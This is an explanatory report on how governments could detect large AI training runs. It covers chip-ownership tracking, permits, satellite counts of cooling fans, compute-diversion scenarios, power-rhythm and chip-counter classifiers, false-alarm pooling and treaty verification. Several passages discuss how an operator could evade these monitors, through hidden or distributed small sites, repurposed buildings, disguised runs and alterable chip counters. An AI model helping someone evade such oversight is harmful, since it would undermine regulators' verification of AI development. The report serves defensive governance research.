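Outsiders mostly have to work out who bought AI chips after the sale, although so few companies make them that they should be easy to follow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates relies on financial disclosures, company statements and analysts' research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that this work has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners.

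Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, and its quarterly figures take time to become final, so many chips will be running before public estimates include them. A government could get better information by asking manufacturers for their order books. It could also track key components through customs records, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests.

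Building permits come earlier. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators and for any gas turbines of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database, the permit applications include the number and size of the generators and often the owner's name, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The generators' total capacity is often a fair guide to the site's peak power, though less so at the very largest sites. Many local governments put these documents online, but others publish nothing, and the company may change the plan described in a permit.

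A request for a grid connection is another early sign. Nearly every large site connects to the grid eventually, even if it starts on its own turbines, and the developer has to tell the utility where the site is and how many megawatts it needs. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centres. But developers often approach several utilities about one project, so a long queue of requests is a poor guide to what they will build.

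### Counting fans from space

A satellite can photograph a site whether or not its owner cooperates. Epoch AI's researchers distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. To count the fans on the cooling units, the researchers buy images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

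Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers estimate each unit's cooling capacity using a statistical model of hundreds of cooling products. At Google's site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, given in a permit, implies almost exactly the same capacity. To estimate chips from power, the researchers assume that the owner installed whichever chips it was buying at the time.

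The Omaha result was unusually good. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but manufacturers' specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two. It once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips yet have no obvious fans outside.

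These errors matter little when the run is sudden. A site that Epoch AI estimates at 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about six days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the run would take between four and eight days, a difference that would change little for an authority.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. The database concentrates on large American sites but has been adding foreign ones, including Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which it puts at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^25 FLOP in under four days. The site's owner reports to no Western authority. Intelligence agencies presumably see more than the database shows, as do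 customers of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own satellite-based tracking, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Reports that arrive afterwards

Two kinds of official document describe a company's past spending and electricity use, but both arrive too late to help detect a training run in progress.

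The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. A training run in January 2027 would appear in a report due in May 2028, as part of an annual total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* argues that an accurate measurement of a site's energy use can be converted into a reasonable estimate of FLOP, so the total could indicate roughly how much computing the site did that year. It would not show how much of that computing was one month's training and how much was eleven months of answering questions.

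Securities filings are quicker. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which shows that Anthropic expects to have far more chips. The more relevant detail here is that Anthropic blamed the quarter's operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which developers sign when they need capacity quickly. But the need may come from having more customers than planned rather than from a training run. The disclosure is also delayed, since a contract signed in July would have become public four months later.

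### Abilene from bare ground to training

The Stargate site in Abilene is one of the best-documented large data centres. Crusoe, the company building it, started construction in June 2024, and satellite images show the land clearing, the first buildings and the roofs in turn. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it had begun early training and inference work on the first racks of chips. Anyone following the images had about a year's notice that a large cluster was coming. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, which puts Abilene near the fastest end.

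The power estimates also hold up well. Epoch AI's six sources put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts. Some were direct reports, and others were based on its models of cooling and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts, so the eight planned buildings would need about 1.2 gigawatts, which matches the capacity that Crusoe announced.

None of this evidence shows when the first large run began. The chips arrived in stages, so OpenAI could have started one in the first buildings while others still had no roofs. By November 2026 the site had about a million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI put all of them on a single job, the job would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and satellite images would show the same chillers, turbines and substation as the week before. A drone with a thermal camera can show that a site is running, but not whether it is training a model, because chips that serve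 customers also give off heat.

Outsiders often can't tell whose work a cluster is running. Epoch AI notes that site rental arrangements are often secret. Its record for *Google Omaha*, a site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, names Google DeepMind as the user but marks that attribution as speculative.

### Moving chips from one job to another

The size of the training run a company could do with the chips it already has depends on how it divides them between different kinds of work. There is a usable public estimate of this split only for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

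Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 870,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, this is what different shifts would allow:

| Chips moved to one run | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of those serving customers | 87,000 | 33 days | 166 days |
| A third of those serving customers | 290,000 | 10 days | 50 days |
| All those used for research and development | 870,000 | 3.3 days | 17 days |

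The last column is the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known. OpenAI rents its chips, so its cloud providers might notice a change in how it uses them. A developer that owns its chips and splits its compute similarly would have no cloud provider to notice. If Meta's laboratory used half its compute for inference, moving a tenth of that half to training would free about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in six days.

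These are upper limits because a developer's chips are spread over many sites, the ones serving customers may be older, and the links between chips may be too slow for training. Much of this does not apply to the sites in the earlier table, because each has hundreds of thousands of chips in one place.

The bottom row is the most worrying. A laboratory could stop its own experiments for seventeen days without inconveniencing anyone outside the company, and its customers would see no change. Its researchers would certainly notice, and a few of them might have some legal protection if they told an official.

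### Whether customers would notice

If a developer suddenly diverted a third of the chips that serve its customers, answers would arrive more slowly, or the company would have to tighten usage limits or raise prices. Independent testers publish the speed and price of the main commercial models, so a sharp change in either would be public within a day or two. But a popular new product or a data centre failure could cause the same change, and developers change their usage limits too often for officials to treat every change as a possible training run.

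A smaller shift could be invisible from outside. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, and at that pace a fleet grows by 5 per cent in about 13 days. That is equal to a tenth of the inference half, the shift in the first row of the table. The company could therefore send two weeks' worth of new chips to the training run without taking capacity from existing customers. If demand was rising just as fast, users would notice that the service had stopped improving, but they would find this hard to tell from an ordinary shortage. There is usually some spare capacity too, because data centres on average draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, partly because chips sit idle.

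The developer could also rent replacement chips to serve its customers. The cloud provider would have a record of the rental, but the use would look like inference rather than training.

SpaceX is an exception, because it now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. If it wanted those chips back for a training run of its own, both rivals would know as soon as it asked, and neither would have much reason to keep the request secret. An authority that wanted early warning of runs on owned clusters could reasonably ask large customers to report when the owner takes back their capacity.

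No published study appears to have tested any of these signs against a known training run. A developer could easily help by sharing the dates of its past runs, which outsiders could compare with the records they have of speed, price and limits.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

The cases so far assume that the authority knows where the chips are, but a state or company under restrictions might build a cluster in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how the chance of finding a cluster falls as the cluster gets smaller, first assuming that the owner does not try to hide it. The training times below again assume 40 per cent utilisation.

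| H100-equivalents | Power | What it looks like from above | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.9 years |

They conclude that outsiders can usually find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that the chances of finding smaller ones drop sharply. A cluster of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

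The evidence for this is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It rests mainly on Joshua Clymer's automated classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records are less selective, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts and cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady load. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

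An owner who does try to hide a cluster has more options. Baker and colleagues mention underwater data centres and hidden rooms inside declared ones, and suggest that suppliers' records of specialised components could help find them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They put the ceiling at roughly a million chips, because about that many would still have no known owner after a thorough search of sales records.

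The other main estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to move nearly all their chips to data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the governments can trace the rest through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario, similarly say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large sites that a country could declare.

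According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the agreement and did it competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project later. That is more than any single site has now, because the world stock is assumed to be far larger by then. Today, 1.4 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips would be about 280,000. If they were all of H100 class and in one place, they could do 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

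Recent experience suggests that tracing chips is harder without such an agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is around 3 per cent of the world's chips, twice the untraced share projected in Plan A. The comparison is a little unfair, because Plan A assumes that Beijing helps with the search, and because smuggled chips go to many buyers, few of whom could assemble a large cluster.

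None of these estimates shows how long it would take to detect a particular site. The best opportunity is probably during construction, when searchers have a year or more to spot cleared land and new cooling equipment in satellite images. An owner who moves chips into an old factory with a good power supply would avoid most of this visible work. After construction, searchers have only as long as the run lasts, and larger sites, which are easier to find, also finish a run sooner.

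Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers could distribute training across several sites. Ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each could do the work of one 10,000-chip site. A satellite would probably find the large site, but the cooling at each small one would be no more conspicuous than a hospital's.

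## Telling training from other work by power and chip readings

Satellite images, permits and sales records can show that a company has enough chips for a sudden training run, but not when it starts one. Measurements of the chips or their power supply might show that. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring from physical or usage data whether chips are training a model, serving users or doing something else. Four studies from 2026 suggest that it can work within seconds or minutes, though so far only in simulations and on a few chips.

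### The rhythm of a training run

When thousands of chips train one model, they usually work in sync. Each chip processes its share of the examples, and then all of them exchange results before starting the next step. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation typically takes 55 to 80 per cent of the cycle, and the chips draw about 30 per cent less power during the exchange. A run whose chips draw 100 megawatts at their peak could therefore swing by about 30 megawatts every second, which grid operators already treat as an engineering problem.

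When a model is serving users, power use may go up and down a great deal, but without the steady frequency seen in training. Requests arrive at random, and the software constantly adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones.

### Finding the rhythm in a site's power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for a meter on a data centre's power supply. A real training run's rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the entire run for minutes or hours. In simulations, a simple test that looked for one frequency standing out over the whole recording found 98 per cent of runs that didn't drift but only 23 per cent of those that drifted moderately.

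The new detector tracks the rhythm as its frequency changes, using a method from submarine sonar. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches for a path across the pieces that stays on strong frequencies and shifts only slowly. A training run produces a continuous path, while serving users produces scattered peaks. If the average strength along the best path is high enough, the detector reports training.

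Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute recordings without a large run would trigger a false alarm. The detector then found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, even with heavy drift. The simulated site also had eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which together used a tenth of the power, so the detector had to distinguish the main run from them.

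The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. If it filters out faster fluctuations before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. At one reading a second, the detector found only a third of the runs. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records total use every 15 or 30 minutes, would not show the rhythm.

### Readings from individual chips

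AI chips already monitor themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which cover power, temperature, clock speeds, processor and memory use, and data traffic. Software can read these counters once a second without slowing the chip or looking at anyone's data or model weights.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. The runs included training, inference and other work such as video rendering and scientific simulation. A classifier built from these recordings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. It did equally well on chip models left out of its training data, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

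An outside probe does not rely on the chip's own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five seconds of data to separate training, inference and non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, a short, quieter phase in which the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

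Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector records the current while the chip does its declared work, and software later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording. In tests on one H200 chip, this caught all 188 periods of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the rate on a busy chip could be much higher.

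The method also depends on good recordings. When Kimpson used a few minutes of recordings from a single day, the software wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector would therefore have to supervise several recording sessions and cover every kind of work the owner declares, and a large company could declare many.

| Study | Source of the readings | Evidence | Length of recording | Main result |
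|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site's power supply | Simulation | 5 minutes | At least 96% of undisguised runs found, 1% false alarms |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 1,404 runs, on up to 8 chips at once | 30 seconds | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cables | 930 recordings of ordinary work | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's cables | 23.4 hours of recordings | 5 seconds, repeated every second | All 188 periods of undeclared training found |

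### What the readings leave open

Nobody has published a test of these methods on a large cluster. The site-level results come entirely from simulation because operators keep their measurements private, and Kimpson and colleagues have not compared their model of inference with real data. A cloud provider could largely settle whether the methods work at this scale by recording one large site's power for a few weeks and publishing the readings with a log of the site's jobs.

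Other work can also produce a regular pattern in the readings. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents may repeat the same steps for hours, and so may a scientific simulation. On one older Nvidia chip, the built-in power control produced a slow oscillation within the range of frequencies the detector searches. When the detector finds a regular pattern, somebody still has to establish the cause.

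Reinforcement learning may cause the opposite mistake, in which training is taken for serving users, because the chips' power use would probably look more like serving while they generate attempts. The four studies concentrate on other kinds of training.

The bigger problem in detecting a sudden run at a leading laboratory is that the laboratory trains models all the time. A training signal is informative at a site that has declared only inference, but a site with dozens of experiments in progress would produce one anyway. A sudden large run there would show up as one strong rhythm replacing many weak ones. The simulated detector can find a dominant run among small ones, so detecting this change seems feasible, but it would need its own test.

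Power readings are also a poor guide to the size of a run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings put only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing a site could have done, because the energy used per operation varies so much. An authority might learn within the hour that a large run had begun, but not whether the company planned to stop at 10^25 FLOP or continue to 10^26.

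### False alarms across many sites

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a regulator watching continuously would repeat the five-minute test 288 times a day at every site:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms per site per day

With 100 sites, that makes about 290 false alarms a day, or 105,000 a year. If one site carried out a single undeclared three-day run that year, the detector would raise about 830 true alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

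However, the true alarms would all come from one site, which would produce about 276 alarms a day during the run, while each of the others would produce about three. The regulator should therefore judge each site on a series of recordings instead of reacting to single alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues describe a way to do this. They compare each recording's score with 5,000 recordings that contain no large run, and calculate the share *p* of those that score at least as high. Each recording then gets a multiplier:

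multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The regulator multiplies the results as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An average recording, with *p* = 0.5, has a multiplier of 0.71, which lowers the product. A recording that only 1 per cent of the comparison recordings match has a multiplier of 5. Five of those in a row give 3,125, so the alarm would come after 25 minutes.

This method aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per site per day, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At the target rate, a regulator with 100 sites would investigate one false alarm every ten days, which a small office could manage. Deliberate disguise lowers accuracy. In the hardest cases, the pooled test often needed hours to detect a run and still missed 13 per cent of runs after a day.

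The calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently, but a job that resembles training will set off the detector for as long as it lasts, which is another reason to keep watching for hours or days. The regulator could learn more by comparing the site's readings with its earlier ones and checking whether the rhythm stops when a batch of documents would be finished, though asking the operator would often be quicker.

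Readings from individual chips need pooling even more. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would label about 3,000 of 100,000 chips serving users as training at any moment. But if the operator moved the whole cluster to one training run, the classifier would label nearly all of them as training, and the jump from 3 per cent to almost 100 would be obvious within a minute. A smaller jump would be harder to interpret, because if many chips are doing the same unusual job, the classifier may misread them all.

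### Detection speed and run length

The table shows how much of a run would remain if the authority became confident after 25 minutes, six hours or a day. It assumes 40 per cent utilisation and a meter already in place.

| Run | Length | Left after 25 minutes | Left after 6 hours | Left after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 6.5 hours | 1 hour | None; it ended 17 hours earlier |
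| 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 | 69 hours | 69 hours | 63 hours | 45 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 29 days | 28 days |

For all but the shortest runs, a full day of monitoring leaves most of the run in which to respond. The EU's notification deadline, by comparison, is two weeks. A seven-hour run would need an almost immediate decision, so the authority and the operator would have to agree in advance whom to call and what would count as a satisfactory explanation.

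### Installing and reading the meters

A cloud provider could start checking its rented clusters for training runs immediately, because it controls the machines and can read the chips' counters itself and compare them with its billing records. The customer can try to disguise its work but can't falsify the readings.

A company that owns its chips also controls the software that reads their counters. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections an outside authority would need before relying on the readings: a way of reading the counters that the owner can't alter, a digital signature on the data as it leaves the chip, and a check that the monitoring software is the approved version. Until chips have all three, a separate meter is the better choice for sites that developers own.

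The regulator, or a contractor it trusts, would have to install that meter, seal it and inspect the seal from time to time. The simplest place for it is the site's main power supply, where one device covers the whole building. Probes on individual chips give clearer readings, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a great many. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the probes on site continuously. A sensible compromise would be one fast meter for the site and a few probes on randomly chosen racks.

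The regulator also has to decide who reads the data. A detailed power record could reveal how busy a company is and when it trains, which competitors would want to know. An on-site computer could run the detector and send only the alarms, as long as the regulator could check that nobody had altered it.

Requiring these meters would probably take a new law. Gargiulo and Kulp note that outside probes would require regulation of their own, and none of the EU, state or federal rules now in force expressly lets a regulator keep a meter in a private data centre. The US government could get meters into some foreign sites sooner by making them a condition of export licences. A voluntary trial would be quicker still, and companies that want to show they keep their promises have some reason to take part.

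Rival states would also worry about spying and sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published design for the devices, keep them off the internet, scan them and take a random sample apart. Inspectors could then open some of the sealed cases at random to look for tampering.

### Checking declared work

A classifier can raise an alarm, but it can't show that a site did only what its owner declared. Researchers propose checking this with compute accounting. They would measure how much computing the site could have done, subtract the work its owner can prove it did, and see whether enough is left for a forbidden run.

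Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for a week, or 16.8 million chip-hours, and its owner proves it did 2 × 10^25 FLOP of permitted work. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work takes 13.9 million chip-hours. The remaining 2.9 million could supply about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. But if the chips could have reached 50 per cent utilisation, the permitted work may have needed only 11.1 million chip-hours, and the rest could supply just over 10^25 FLOP.

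A modest error in one assumption therefore changes the answer. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest checking each declared job's power readings against those expected for that job.

The owner also has to prove that it did the work it declared. The verifier could pick random stretches of a training run, repeat them from saved copies of the weights and compare the results. Kimpson and colleagues' study of covert compute found that re-running declared work makes the limit that power readings place on covert compute much tighter. But the verifier needs the owner's code, data and weights, so rivals would need a data centre that both trust not to leak them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends building one, along with special-purpose verification hardware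 in ordinary data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines such hardware, a gateway that makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The verifier could later ask the owner to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

With attestation, the chip would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. In principle, this gives the most exact record, and some recent chips have part of the necessary security. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that chips would need protection against skilled physical tampering, and that careless designs could expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues add that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million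 flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

These checks mostly work after a training run has ended. They would deter a company that expected to be caught and help an authority decide whether an alarm was justified. But only live readings can reveal a three-day run in time to stop it.

### Treaty proposals and present use

Most proposals for international agreements rely more on inspectors than on sensors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include separate monitoring devices, four include checks built into the chips, and three include re-running declared work.

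Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify work from power use alone when the operator is a determined state. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for efficient training across groups. This would make a sudden run much harder to start, because the operator would first have to rewire the cluster. The method would suit sites that only serve users, but not a laboratory that needs large clusters for permitted training.

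No government is publicly known to use power or chip readings to detect AI training. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. There has been no public sign of change since, though intelligence agencies may do more in secret.

A government could adopt some of these methods much sooner than others. Fast power meters already exist, so a trial at a few sites could begin within months if the owners agreed. For secure counters in the chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them.
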